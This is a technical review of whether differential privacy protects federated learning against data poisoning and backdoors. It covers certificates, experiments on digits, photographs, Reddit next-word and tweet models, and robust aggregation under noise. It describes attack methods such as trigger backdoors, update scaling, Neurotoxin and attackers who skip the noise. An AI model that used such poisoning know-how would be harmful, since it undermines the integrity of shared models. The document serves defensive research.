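With all ten classes of digits or photographs, the certified numbers of attackers were small, because reasonable accuracy required a larger ε. At an ε of 5.5, tolerating even one attacker would require F<sub>A</sub> to be more than 60,000 times F<sub>B</sub>.

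When Xie and colleagues gave clients different mixtures of classes and different amounts of data, the models became less confident and tolerated fewer attackers. The best ε for the digits was 0.62 with evenly shuffled data, but 0.28 with moderately uneven data and 0.41 with more uneven data. An operator therefore can't assume that an ε chosen on balanced data will give the best protection on imbalanced data.

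At the same ε, the way the server clipped updates also affected how many attackers the certificate covered. Some versions clipped the whole update and others clipped each layer separately, using either a fixed bound or the median length. No version certified resistance to the most attackers on all three tasks.

### Certificates for poisoned examples

The formula also applies under record-level privacy, where k counts poisoned examples instead of clients. In this version, ten clients each ran DP-SGD on their own data. Each example belongs to only one client, so the ε of the whole procedure is the largest ε of any client, not the sum of all the clients' ε values.

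Example-level privacy gave higher accuracy than client-level privacy. At the ε that certified the most poisoned examples, accuracy was 99.6 per cent on the digits and 81 per cent on the photographs, compared with 99.9 and 91 per cent without noise. But its guarantee covers much less. At an ε of about 0.4, the digit model tolerated about 12 poisoned examples, whereas the client-level model tolerated about five malicious clients, whatever data they held or updates they sent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different numbers of clients.

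The record-level certificate also assumes that attackers change only their data and still apply the clipping and noise. Client-level privacy with a trusted server doesn't need this assumption, because the server clips every update after receiving it.

### Ordinary inputs and backdoors

Xie and colleagues calculated certified accuracy on clean test images, which measures protection against untargeted attacks. The theorem also covers backdoors if the operator applies it to images that contain the trigger. It then guarantees that poisoning doesn't change the class the model chooses for such an image. However, the operator usually doesn't know the trigger.

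The limit on the attacker's average cost addresses backdoors more directly. Xie and colleagues extended Ma and colleagues' result from poisoned examples to malicious clients, and compared the limit with the measured cost of several backdoor and label-changing attacks. The measured cost was close to the limit when there were few attackers or when the attackers poisoned all their data, but far from it when there were many attackers. Multiplying the poisoned updates by 50 or 100 made little difference, as expected, since clipping limits the size of each update.

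As ε shrank in these experiments, the limit on the attacker's cost always rose, but the number of attackers that a prediction could tolerate eventually fell. The cost measures only whether the attack succeeds. Enough noise to ruin the model can prevent a reliable backdoor, but it also prevents the model from giving confident correct answers.

### One model or a thousand

The certificate applies to the average over all possible training runs, but an operator normally trains and deploys only one model. An average confidence of 0.7 in the correct class could mean that three models in ten are completely confident in a wrong answer. For a single training run, differential privacy limits only the probability of producing a bad model.

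Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a neural network, so Xie and colleagues estimated it by repeating the training 1,000 times. Allowing for chance errors in the estimates at 99 per cent certainty means subtracting 0.048 from F<sub>A</sub> and adding it to F<sub>B</sub>. On the digits at ε = 0.63, this correction alone reduces the number of attackers tolerated at complete confidence from four to two.

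Clipping and adding noise took almost no extra time. On the Twitter posts, a round lasted 6.11 seconds with them and 6.06 without. Repeating a three-round training run 1,000 times takes about five hours if the runs are done one after another, and less on several machines. But few operators could repeat a training process that many times if it needs thousands of rounds on users' phones.

Each extra run also adds to the privacy loss. If the losses are simply added, 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 give a total ε of 630. Xie and colleagues kept the total to about 10 on the photographs by using 70 runs at ε = 0.145. They certified up to about four attackers, but with only 80 per cent certainty. The certificate doesn't depend on the total, because the formula uses the ε of a single run.

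### How many attackers is four?

Four attackers among 200 clients is 2 per cent, but the proportion can be far smaller in a large system. McMahan and colleagues calculated an ε of 1.28 for a million phones after 1,000 rounds. A prediction with average confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 would then tolerate only one malicious phone in the million, even ignoring δ. The threat looks smaller if we compare the push with the noise, as in the earlier example, because ten phones would have a combined push of about a third of the noise. The certificate is probably stricter than necessary, partly because group privacy assumes the worst possible effect at each of the k steps.

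The certified numbers may be too high. Xie and colleagues compare clean data with data in which attackers have replaced k clients. Replacing one client can change the sum of clipped updates by 2S, but their procedure sets the noise for a change of S. If their values of ε apply only to adding or removing a client, the certificates cover only half as many attackers as stated.

Weak differential privacy usually gives no certificate of resistance to poisoning. With confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, certifying resistance to one attacker requires an ε below 2.3. Any protection provided by less noise has to be shown by experiment.

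Xie and colleagues' certificate requires clients to trust the server to see their updates and add the noise honestly. A certificate for client-side noise would need a separate analysis, which they left for future work.

### Other ways to certify a model

An earlier method, *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), avoids repeated training. After each round, the server clips the whole model instead of each client's update. It scales down the parameters if their norm exceeds a limit, then adds Gaussian noise before the next round. After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes their most common prediction for each input. A clear majority means that small changes to the parameters would not alter the prediction.

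CRFL's certificate gives the size of backdoor that a prediction can withstand, measured by how far the attackers altered the features and labels of their training examples. The guarantee also depends on how many examples they poisoned, how many attackers there were and how long training lasted. CRFL requires training only one model, so it takes much less computation than estimating an average over 1,000 runs.

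In exchange, CRFL makes stronger assumptions about the attack. It assumes that all the attackers attack once, in the same round, by training on poisoned examples and scaling up their updates. The certificates from client-level differential privacy cover any behaviour by the attackers in any round. Noise reduces accuracy in both approaches. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that adding noise lets CRFL certify against larger backdoors but visibly reduces accuracy.

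Another approach, which the CRFL paper attributes to Cao and colleagues, trains hundreds of models, each on a different subset of the clients, and has them vote on each prediction. If the subsets are small enough, a few malicious clients can't be in most of them, so the method can certify predictions against those clients without adding noise.

Newer papers look for other ways to derive certificates. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) proposes a single framework for poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives guarantees against backdoors from differential privacy. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how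 much two probability distributions differ. These measures can describe an attack's effect in more detail than a single pair of ε and δ values, so they could in principle reduce the slack that group privacy introduces.

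## How far has differential privacy reduced attacks in experiments?

Clipping and noise cut a backdoor's success rate from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent or less in some experiments, but barely lowered it in others. The large reductions mostly come from tests with few attackers. Adding enough noise for a privacy guarantee usually reduced accuracy a lot. Clipping alone often achieved much of the reduction in backdoor success with little loss of accuracy.

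### Clipping and weak noise on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues tested an attack meant to make the model read 30 people's handwritten 7s as 1s. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits sorted by writer, and gave each of 3,383 clients about 100 images. Attackers made up 3.3 per cent of the clients in every round. Naseri and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 89 to 5 per cent with a clipping bound of 3.

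Honest clients gave the defence some help, because they could hold correctly labelled 7s written by the people whose 7s the attacker targeted. The backdoor became harder to install as the attacker targeted more people's 7s, even with a bound of 10, which was too loose to stop the attack.

Sun and colleagues did not calculate an ε for weak differential privacy. If their noise had a standard deviation of 0.025, the noise multiplier was only 0.15, compared with 1 in McMahan and colleagues' private training. Sun and colleagues chose the clipping bound and the noise by experiment and gave no rule for setting them on other tasks.

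### Four tasks with a privacy guarantee

Naseri and colleagues ran a similar experiment with enough noise for a stricter privacy guarantee. They also added three tasks, each with one attacker in every round.

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 2,400 | 24 | Digits with one white pixel in the corner become 0s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 10 | Red cars become cats |
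| Reddit comments, next word | 51,548 | About 10 | Three sentences about London get the attacker's endings |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 660,120 | About 99 | Tweets containing "I feel great" become negative |

One malicious client in every round is a demanding test for a large system. If the server picked clients at random, an attacker would need to control about 100 of the 2,400 digit clients, or about 5,000 of the Reddit users, to average one per round.

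The next table gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy, both in per cent. The Reddit success rates are averages over the three sentences. Client-side noise protected single records, and aggregation-level noise protected whole clients, so their ε values are not comparable.

| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 / 92 | 90 / 84 | 81 / 20 | 95 / 80 |
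| Clipping alone | 37 / 90 | 26 / unchanged | 64 / 20 | 43 / unchanged |
| Weak differential privacy | 16 / 90 | 14 / little change | 57 / 17 | 35 / little change |
| Client-side noise, ε from 1.7 to 3 | 10 / 62 or 69 | 10 / 67 | 48 / 15 | 20 / 58 |
| Aggregation-level noise, ε from 1.2 to 3 | 6 / 78 | 8 / 78 | 43 / 16 | 15 / 55 |

Noise with a privacy guarantee gave the lowest attack success rates on all four tasks. An ε of 3 is generally too high for the certificates discussed earlier, so the protection at that level has only been shown experimentally. On the digits, a success rate near 10 per cent may mean that the backdoor had disappeared, because about a tenth of ordinary digits are 0s.

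Accuracy on the digits fell by 14 percentage points with aggregation-level noise and by 23 or 30 points with client-side noise (the paper gives the accuracy as both 69 and 62 per cent), although Naseri and colleagues call the loss limited. On Reddit, accuracy fell by only 4 or 5 points, but that was a fifth to a quarter of the model's accuracy without the noise. On the tweets, the private models were barely better than guessing between positive and negative, so there would be little reason to deploy them.

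Less noise preserved more accuracy but lost much of the protection. On the digits, client-side noise at ε = 7.5 gave an attack success rate of 47 per cent and an accuracy of 82 per cent. Aggregation-level noise at ε = 8 gave a success rate of 38 per cent and an accuracy of 83 per cent. The pattern was the same on the photographs, with success rates of 43 per cent for client-side noise at ε = 7 and 48 per cent for aggregation-level noise at ε = 6.

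### Larger shares of attackers

Naseri and colleagues also increased the number of attackers. In the digit experiments, 100 clients held 2,400 images each and all took part in every round. With ten attackers, aggregation-level noise at ε = 3 reduced the attack's success rate from 67 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent. With 30 attackers who all applied client-side noise, the success rate fell from 97 to 35 per cent and accuracy from 96 to about 70 per cent.

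The photographs were harder to defend. With ten attackers among 100 clients, the attack's success rate was 58 per cent without a defence, 36 per cent with client-side noise and 30 per cent with aggregation-level noise. The two defences lowered accuracy from about 93 per cent to 78 and 79 per cent respectively. When a tenth of the Reddit users were attackers, aggregation-level noise reduced the average success rate from 82 to 46 per cent.

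In all these tests, noise reduced the attack without eliminating it. The digit experiment showed near-complete protection with one attacker in 24 clients, so an operator who expects one client in ten to be malicious can't rely on that result.

### How much of the benefit comes from clipping?

In the most quoted comparison from Naseri and colleagues, the attack success rate was 37 per cent with clipping alone, at a clipping bound of 5, and 6 per cent with aggregation-level noise. With a bound of 3, clipping alone reduced the rate to 7 per cent and left accuracy at about 90 per cent. Aggregation-level noise reduced the success rate by only one more point and lowered accuracy by 12 points.

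Clipping alone contributed less on the other tasks. On the photographs, aggregation-level noise lowered the success rate by 82 points, and clipping alone lowered it by 64. The corresponding reductions were 80 and 52 points on the tweets, and 38 and about 17 on Reddit. These figures come from a single clipping bound per task, and a smaller bound might have lowered the success rate further, as it did on the digits.

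A privacy guarantee didn't always protect better than clipping. On the photographs, aggregation-level noise at ε = 6 left the attack's success rate at 48 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for clipping alone. On the digits, weak differential privacy reduced the success rate to 16 per cent, while aggregation-level noise at ε = 8 left it at 38 per cent and gave lower accuracy. One likely reason is that ε depends on the noise multiplier and not on the clipping bound. An operator therefore can't judge the protection from ε alone, because two systems can have the same ε even though one lets an attacker move the model much further per round.

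Clipping did not fully stop the attacks when 50 of the 100 clients were attackers. It reduced the success rate from 98 to 47 per cent on the digits, but only from 85 to 68 per cent on the photographs. Weak differential privacy reduced these rates further, to 42 and 60 per cent, but also lowered accuracy.

A better-designed attack can also be more effective under the same clipping bound. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that their attack might not be the strongest possible under such a bound, especially if the attacker can plan over several rounds. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) introduced an attack that anticipates other clients' updates, and it worked under a tight bound even with few opportunities to attack. The paper still recommends keeping the bound as one of several defences, because it prevents model replacement.

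### A less favourable result

*Your Privacy My Cloak* reports much weaker protection from client-side, record-level noise. Its experiments on MNIST used 120 clients, with 30 taking part in each round. About half of each client's images showed one digit, so the data had label skew. The attackers added an 8-by-8-pixel white square to half of their images and labelled those images as one chosen digit. In the results below, the attackers clipped their gradients and added noise exactly as honest clients did, and the server used no other defence.

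| Attackers among 30 clients | ε | Clipping bound | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 41% | 89% |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 91% |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 97% | 89% |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 97% | 90% |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 77% | 79% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 72% | 62% |
| 6 | 5 | 20 | 98% | 92% |

Two attackers who skipped the noise succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and six almost always succeeded. At ε = 5, adding the noise therefore roughly halved the success rate of two attackers but barely changed that of six. Reducing ε to 1 lowered the success rate of six attackers by 19 points and accuracy by 10. Lowering the clipping bound from 10 to 1 was a worse trade-off. It lowered the success rate by 24 points and accuracy by 28, probably because the smaller steps slowed down all learning.

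The apparently perfect attack at ε = 0.5 isn't really a backdoor. The model's accuracy was 11.35 per cent, the same as the share of 1s in the standard MNIST test set, so it probably called almost every image a 1, whether or not the image contained the white square. A high attack success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor when main-task accuracy has collapsed.

Label skew had little effect on the attack's success rate. Six attackers at ε = 5 succeeded 95 per cent of the time on evenly shuffled data and 97 per cent of the time on the skewed data.

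The type of backdoor mattered more. At ε = 1, six attackers who split the trigger into parts succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. The noise accounted for little of this, because the same attack succeeded only 25 per cent of the time when the attackers did not add it. The Neurotoxin attack targets the parameters that honest clients change least. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time with the noise and 99 per cent when the attackers did not add it, but main-task accuracy with the noise was only 51 per cent.

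### Why the results differ

The two sets of results on digits are closer than their headline figures suggest. With client-side noise at ε = 7.5 and one attacker among 24 clients, Naseri and colleagues found an attack success rate of 47 per cent. With similar noise at ε = 5 and two attackers among 30, *Your Privacy My Cloak* reports 41 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing results for a strict ε and one attacker with results for a looser ε and six attackers.

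It also matters whether privacy protects each record or each client. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, each client has about 500 MNIST images, and about 250 of an attacker's are poisoned. If each image's gradient is clipped to a length of at most S, the poisoned images can together push the attacker's copy of the model by up to 250S in one training step. The noise multiplier was 10.7 at ε = 5 and 45 at ε = 1, so the push can be up to 23 times the noise at ε = 5 and more than five times at ε = 1. The real push was probably smaller, since the gradients may have been shorter than S and would not all have pointed in the same direction. Under client-level privacy, the client's whole update has a length of at most S, so a noise multiplier of 1 is enough to match it.

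The results differ even more on Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets. Naseri and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 20 per cent with client-side noise at ε = 1.9. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, the rate was 93 per cent with two attackers at ε = 5 and 99 per cent with six attackers at ε = 1. The models were weak in both papers. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, accuracy was 65 per cent with two attackers and 58 per cent with six.

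The experiments differed in the proportion of attackers and the size of clients, which could explain this. Attackers made up about 1 per cent of participants in each round of the experiment with the favourable result, and between 7 and 20 per cent in the other. Naseri and colleagues treated each Twitter account as a client, with an average of 2.4 tweets each, so protecting one tweet was almost the same as protecting the whole client. The other experiment divided 64,000 tweets among 120 clients, or about 530 each.

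The backdoors also differed. Honest clients' tweets containing "I feel great" are mostly positive, so training on them would counteract a backdoor that makes the model label such tweets negative. *Your Privacy My Cloak* used rare examples that honest clients were unlikely to have, so honest training did little to counteract the backdoor.

The results on digits still differ at larger attacker shares. Naseri and colleagues measured a success rate of 35 per cent with 30 per cent attackers, while the success rate was 97 per cent with 20 per cent attackers in the newer experiment. The newer experiment's 64-pixel square is probably easier to learn than the earlier one's single pixel. Accuracy also fell much further in the earlier experiment, to about 70 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in the newer one. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

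### Untargeted attacks

Noise that damages the model helps an untargeted attacker, who doesn't need to hide a backdoor inside a working model. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested untargeted attacks with two attackers among 20 clients. Every client ran DP-SGD with record-level privacy. The data were close to evenly shuffled, which favoured the honest clients.

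The attackers trained their copies of the model to make as many mistakes as possible, while still clipping the gradients and adding the noise. In a stronger version of the attack, they then scaled up the result to cancel the honest clients' updates, as in model replacement. The table gives main-task accuracy.

| Data and model | ε | No attack | Training for mistakes | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
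| MNIST digits, small network | 13 | 95% | 15% | 11% |
| Pictures of clothing, small network | 13 | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small network | 85 | 51% | 26% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, larger network | 85 | 63% | 39% | 10% |

With scaling, two attackers reduced every model to about the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. The ε values are high, so stricter privacy might have changed the results, though it would also have lowered accuracy before any attack. The attack succeeded despite the noise, but all these runs included it, so they don't show how much it helped.

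Scaling worked because DP-SGD clips gradients during local training but does not limit the length of the finished update. The bound of mS/K on the attackers' combined influence applies only if the server clips the updates it receives. Xie and colleagues' client-level models, trained with such clipping, stayed accurate against ten attackers, although their task had only two classes and the attackers' share was half as large.

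Wang and colleagues also attacked a protocol that does restrict what clients send. Each client replaces every parameter of its model with one of two permitted values, chosen partly at random. On MNIST, two attackers who followed the randomisation procedure still reduced accuracy from 89 to 11 per cent. Even when each parameter is limited, an attacker who can shift thousands of them at once can still have a large effect on the model.

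Attackers can also use the noise as the attack. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who controls many fake or compromised clients. Honest clients added noise to their updates. The paper calls this client-level privacy, although clients with more examples added less noise, as one would expect of record-level noise. The attacker's clients either added more noise than the rest or coordinated their noise so that it all had the same sign and did not cancel in the average. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this slowed the model's learning and sometimes kept it from converging.

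Where the noise is added may matter even when attackers cannot tamper with it. *DP-BREM* (2023) analyses a server that limits how far each client's contribution may differ from the previous round's average. Noise added by clients scatters honest contributions more widely, so the limit distorts them more and the server contains attackers less well. Noise added after this step does not interfere with the limit.

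The paper derives bounds on how slowly training converges to a solution. Let ρ be a measure of how much honest clients' gradients vary, m the number of attackers, d the number of parameters and σ the size of the noise. Without constants and the factors that the methods share, the bounds grow as follows.

| Where the noise enters | Bound | No attackers | Eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | ρ√(1 + m) | 1 | 3 |
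| Client side | (ρ + σ√d)√(1 + m) | 4 | 12 |
| Aggregation level | ρ√(1 + m + σ√d) | 2 | 3.5 |

The last two columns give an example with ρ = 1 and σ√d = 3. Client-side noise multiplies the attackers' effect, so eight attackers add 8 to the bound. The same attackers add only 1.5 with aggregation-level noise, because the noise and the attackers' effect are added under the square root. The gap widens as the model grows, because σ√d increases with the number of parameters. These figures are upper limits on the damage. The analysis also assumes that honest clients' gradients come from one common distribution, which is not true when clients hold different mixtures of classes.

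## Does the protection hold when attackers skip the noise or the server also filters updates?

Client-side noise limits attackers only if they follow the procedure and add it, but they can't avoid noise that the server adds after receiving their updates. Noise also makes malicious updates harder for the server to pick out, because it makes the honest ones less alike. Filtering can still work, and in theory it works better if the server filters before adding noise.

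### Attackers who skip the noise

In the client-side results from Naseri and colleagues described so far, the attackers added noise like everyone else. In a further test, only the honest clients added noise, and the backdoor was more successful than with no noise at all. The noise still reduced main-task accuracy, which fell with 30 attackers among 100 clients from about 96 to 76 per cent on the handwritten digits and from about 90 to 73 per cent on the photographs.

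Naseri and colleagues explain that clipping and noise limit which models an honest client can reach, while an attacker who ignores them is not limited this way and so affects the average more. Noise probably also slows the honest training that would otherwise undo the backdoor. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, two attackers succeeded about twice as often when they skipped the noise.

Client-side noise therefore works only against attackers who can't change the program on the device, such as those limited to data poisoning.

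### What a server can enforce

A server can measure every update and shorten any that exceeds a limit, but it can't tell whether the client added noise. An update without noise may look suspiciously short. If the server rejects short updates, however, an attacker can lengthen theirs deliberately, and the server can't tell that extra length from random noise.

Client-side noise also forces the server to set a loose limit on the length of updates. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each client clips its update to length 1 and then adds noise of standard deviation 1 to every parameter. The noise, and therefore an honest client's noisy update, has a length of about 1,000. If the server accepts updates of that length, an attacker who skips the noise can push the model 1,000 times as far as any honest client. In an average over 100 clients, this push is about 100 times the standard deviation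 of the noise in that direction. If the server shortens every update to length 1, the attacker keeps the same advantage, because the honest contributions also shrink to about a thousandth of their size.

A loose limit may still be better than none, since Wang and colleagues' scaling attack worked against a server that set no limit.

When a trusted server adds the noise at aggregation, it first clips each update to length 1, which removes the attacker's advantage. If the clients supply the noise in small shares under secure aggregation, attackers can withhold their shares. *DP-BREM* describes one remedy, which is to make each share large enough that the honest clients' shares alone reach the required total. If 80 of 100 clients are honest and everyone adds a share, the sum contains about 12 per cent more noise than a trusted server would have added. With full client-side noise, it would contain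 ten times as much as with a trusted server.

### Why noise hides outliers

Many servers replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which discards or discounts updates that differ from the rest. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging the rest. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, and Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. All these rules assume honest updates resemble each other more than they resemble malicious ones.

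Noise weakens that assumption. Suppose that, before adding noise, all honest clients have the same update and an attacker's update is a distance of 3 from it. Everyone, including the attacker, then adds noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each parameter. The table shows how far each noisy update typically lies from the original honest update.

| Parameters in the model | Honest client | Attacker | Gap |
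|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 10.44 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.00 | 100.04 | 0.04 |

An honest client's distance varies by about 0.07 between draws of the noise, regardless of model size. The attacker clearly stands out in the two smaller models, but in the largest, the gap between the attacker and honest clients is smaller than this random variation. A filter based on distance would therefore often miss the attacker or discard honest clients in the largest model.

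### A test of detection under noise

Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* with ten clients, up to three of them malicious in most runs. The models were trained to recognise attacks in two network traffic datasets, one from ordinary computers and one from internet-connected devices, and to read handwritten digits. The malicious clients either flipped the labels of their training data or reversed the signs of their model's parameters.

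The server checked for attacks by testing each new shared model on secret data and raising an alarm if the error rate jumped. The table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the share of cases in which the server correctly judged whether an attack was under way.

| | Computer traffic | Device traffic | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 99% | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy with noise | 91% | 73% | 92% |
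| Accuracy with flipped labels | 88% | 69% | 86% |
| Accuracy with reversed parameters | 63% | 39% | 70% |
| Correct judgements, flipped labels | 98.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Correct judgements, reversed parameters | 98.5% | 90.5% | 98.5% |

When the server had no secret test data, the clients tested the model and reported the results. In the example Aggarwal and colleagues give, this also detected the attack, but one round later, after the server had already sent out the poisoned model.

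The server identified attackers by measuring how far each client's update lay from the average, sorting the distances into two clusters and treating the smaller cluster as malicious. This method relies on the gap in distance between malicious and honest clients. Going from weak noise (ε = 10) to strong noise (ε = 0.1) reduced that gap by 48 per cent on computer traffic and 81 per cent on device traffic. It reduced the difference in error rate between attacked and clean models less, by 33 and 41 per cent.

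Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that noise does not significantly hinder detection unless it is very strong, but they kept the noise to a minimum in the 100 runs that measured how reliably the server identified attackers. The server could barely identify even a single malicious client when it had poisoned only 5 per cent of its data. All the clients had similar data, and the study left backdoors for future work. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged wouldn't trigger an alarm based on the error rate. Nokia, which employs three of the authors, has filed a patent application covering the methods.

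The study also argues that noise matters less with larger models and more clients. Its identification method divides each distance by the number of parameters d. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter and K the number of clients, the noise contributes a quantity whose mean square is

$$\frac{K+1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{d}$$

The calculation assumes that a client's noise is independent of the average, although the average includes that noise. Correcting this changes K + 1 to K − 1, which makes little difference. Either way, the noise term shrinks as the model grows but hardly depends on the number of clients. For example, going from 10 to 1,000 clients changes the first factor in the uncorrected version from 1.1 to 1.001.

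Dividing by d also shrinks the difference the server looks for. If the attacker's update differs from the honest ones by a fixed length, its contribution shrinks as 1/d, while the noise term typically shrinks only as 1/√d. A larger model then makes the attacker harder to find, as in the earlier example. The study's conclusion could hold if the attacker's difference grows with the model. Aggarwal and colleagues clip each parameter separately, which allows such growth. But a given ε would then require more noise in a larger model, and the formula keeps the noise constant.

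They also trained four networks with 13,600 to 1.38 million parameters. The larger ones stayed more accurate under noise and flipped labels, but the experiment did not measure detection.

### An apparent incompatibility

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, asked whether a robust aggregation rule can still guarantee anything when it receives noisy gradients. In distributed computing, "Byzantine" participants are those who may behave arbitrarily. The analysis assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the procedure but may try to learn about clients' data, so each client adds its own noise at every step.

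Their standard of robustness requires the combined gradient to point, on average, within a set angle of the true one, whatever the malicious clients send. The usual way to prove this is to show that honest gradients don't vary too much in comparison with the length of the true gradient g:

$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d\sigma^2}}{\|g\|} \le \kappa$$

V is the variance of honest gradients without noise, and κ is a limit that depends on the aggregation rule and the share of attackers. The noise adds dσ² to the variance, so the noise matters more in larger models. A client can reduce σ by increasing the batch size b, because each example then has less influence on the averaged gradient.

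For minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the group of K − m clients whose gradients lie closest together, their proof implies that the condition can hold only if

$$b \ge \frac{8\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}\cdot\frac{m}{K-m}$$

For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, each client would need about 17,000 examples per step if one in ten clients were an attacker, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. This ε covers a single step, and the total for all of training would be higher.

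Other rules have similar conditions. The table applies them to ResNet-50, ignoring constant factors.

| Rule | Condition | Example for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum or median | b at least about √(Kd) | Batches of about 51,000 with 100 clients |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | m/K at most about b/(√d + b) | At most 2% attackers with batches of 100 |
| Trimmed mean | m/K at most about b²/(d + b²) | At most 0.04% attackers with batches of 100 |

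Guerraoui and colleagues tested the conflict on a very small model (69 parameters) that detects fraudulent websites. Five of the 11 clients were malicious, and the server used minimum-diameter averaging. With batches of 10, noise alone hampered training. With batches of 50, training withstood either the noise or the attack, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. With batches of 500, the model trained well despite both. The researchers conclude that the conflict may be hard to resolve in practice, but not strictly impossible.

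They also proved that, for a class of simple learning problems, the training error after T steps can be proportional to

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}{T\,b^2\varepsilon^2}$$

Without the noise, the error would not depend on d. However, the proof that the error can be this large uses a hypothetical rule that outputs one honest client's gradient and ignores the rest. A rule that averages many honest gradients would cancel part of the noise. Private training is harder in larger models even when nobody attacks, so the dependence on d doesn't by itself show a conflict between privacy and robustness.

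### The extra cost of combining privacy and robustness

Two years later, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), including four of the same researchers, reached a less pessimistic conclusion in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They pointed out that the earlier analysis relied on a condition sufficient for robustness but stricter than necessary. They instead measured how far the trained model's error on honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible error.

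They again assume a curious server, so each client has to protect its own records. Let L be the number of examples each client holds, and let H measure how much honest clients' gradients differ because their data differ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, no method can guarantee an error smaller than

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 K L^2} + \frac{m}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 L^2} + \frac{m}{K}H^2$$

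The table gives an example with a million parameters, 100 clients, 10 attackers, 1,000 examples per client, ε = 1 and H = 1.

| Source of the error | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | d/(ε²KL²) | 0.01 |
| Combining privacy with robustness | m/(Kε²L²) | 0.0000001 |
| Robustness alone | mH²/K | 0.1 |

Combining differential privacy with filtering causes an additional loss of accuracy because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. If m of the K clients are attackers, any group of K − m clients could be the honest one, so the server's result has to be close to the average of every such group. This makes the result depend noticeably on each client's data, which differential privacy restricts. The additional loss is m/d times the loss from privacy alone, where d is the number of model parameters, so it is negligible when the model has many more parameters than there are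 attackers.

That is the best case, and common aggregation rules may do much worse. In the known limit on the median's error, the term for combining privacy with robustness is d times as large. In the example, this raises the term from 0.0000001 to 0.1, ten times the error term for privacy alone.

Allouah and colleagues avoid this factor with a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging. For every group of K − m clients, the server finds the direction in which the group's updates vary most. It then averages the updates from the group for which this variation is smallest. Noise is spread across all directions, so its variation in any one direction is much smaller than its total variation, which affects distances. Attackers have to add a lot of variation in one direction to move the average far.

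The rule is impractical for large systems. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose a group of 10 suspects from 100 clients, and the computation for each group can grow with the cube of the number of parameters. Allouah and colleagues report encouraging results, but only from small experiments.

They prove the lower limit on the error only for estimating an average. For 100 clients with 1,000 examples each, the theorem formally requires ε below about 0.007, though they say a slightly weaker version would not need this restriction. Their method's error matches this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, on a class of problems simpler than training neural networks.

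The conflict also depends on who adds the noise. Allouah and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that privacy and robustness help each other when clients can trust the server with their data. They also cite a result that client-side privacy and robustness don't interfere with each other if attackers corrupt only their data and then add the noise honestly.

### Filtering first and adding the noise afterwards

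*DP-BREM* uses a trusted server. It was designed for groups of organisations such as hospitals, and it protects individual records.

1. Each client computes the gradient of every example in a random batch, clips each gradient to a length R, and averages them.
2. The client combines this average with those from earlier steps, giving older ones less weight. The result is its momentum.
3. The server compares each client's momentum with the previous noisy overall momentum and clips the difference to a length C.
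4. The server adds up the clipped differences, adds noise once, and uses the result to update the overall momentum and the model.

Momentum makes persistent attackers easier to spot. If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the earlier momentum a weight of 0.9, random variation between an honest client's steps shrinks to about 23 per cent of its original size, while a malicious push that always points the same way doesn't shrink. The server can then use a smaller C, the limit on how far each client can pull away from the previous momentum, without distorting honest contributions as much. Because of this limit, m attackers can shift the average by at most mC/K relative to sending no difference.

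The clipping bound R limits the influence of one record, while C limits the influence of one client. If R = 1 and a client's batch contains 100 examples, adding or removing one record changes the client's momentum by at most 0.01. The server needs only enough noise to hide that change, even if C is much larger. For a client with batches of 10, one record can change the momentum by up to 0.1, so the same noise protects that client's records less if it samples its data at the same rate.

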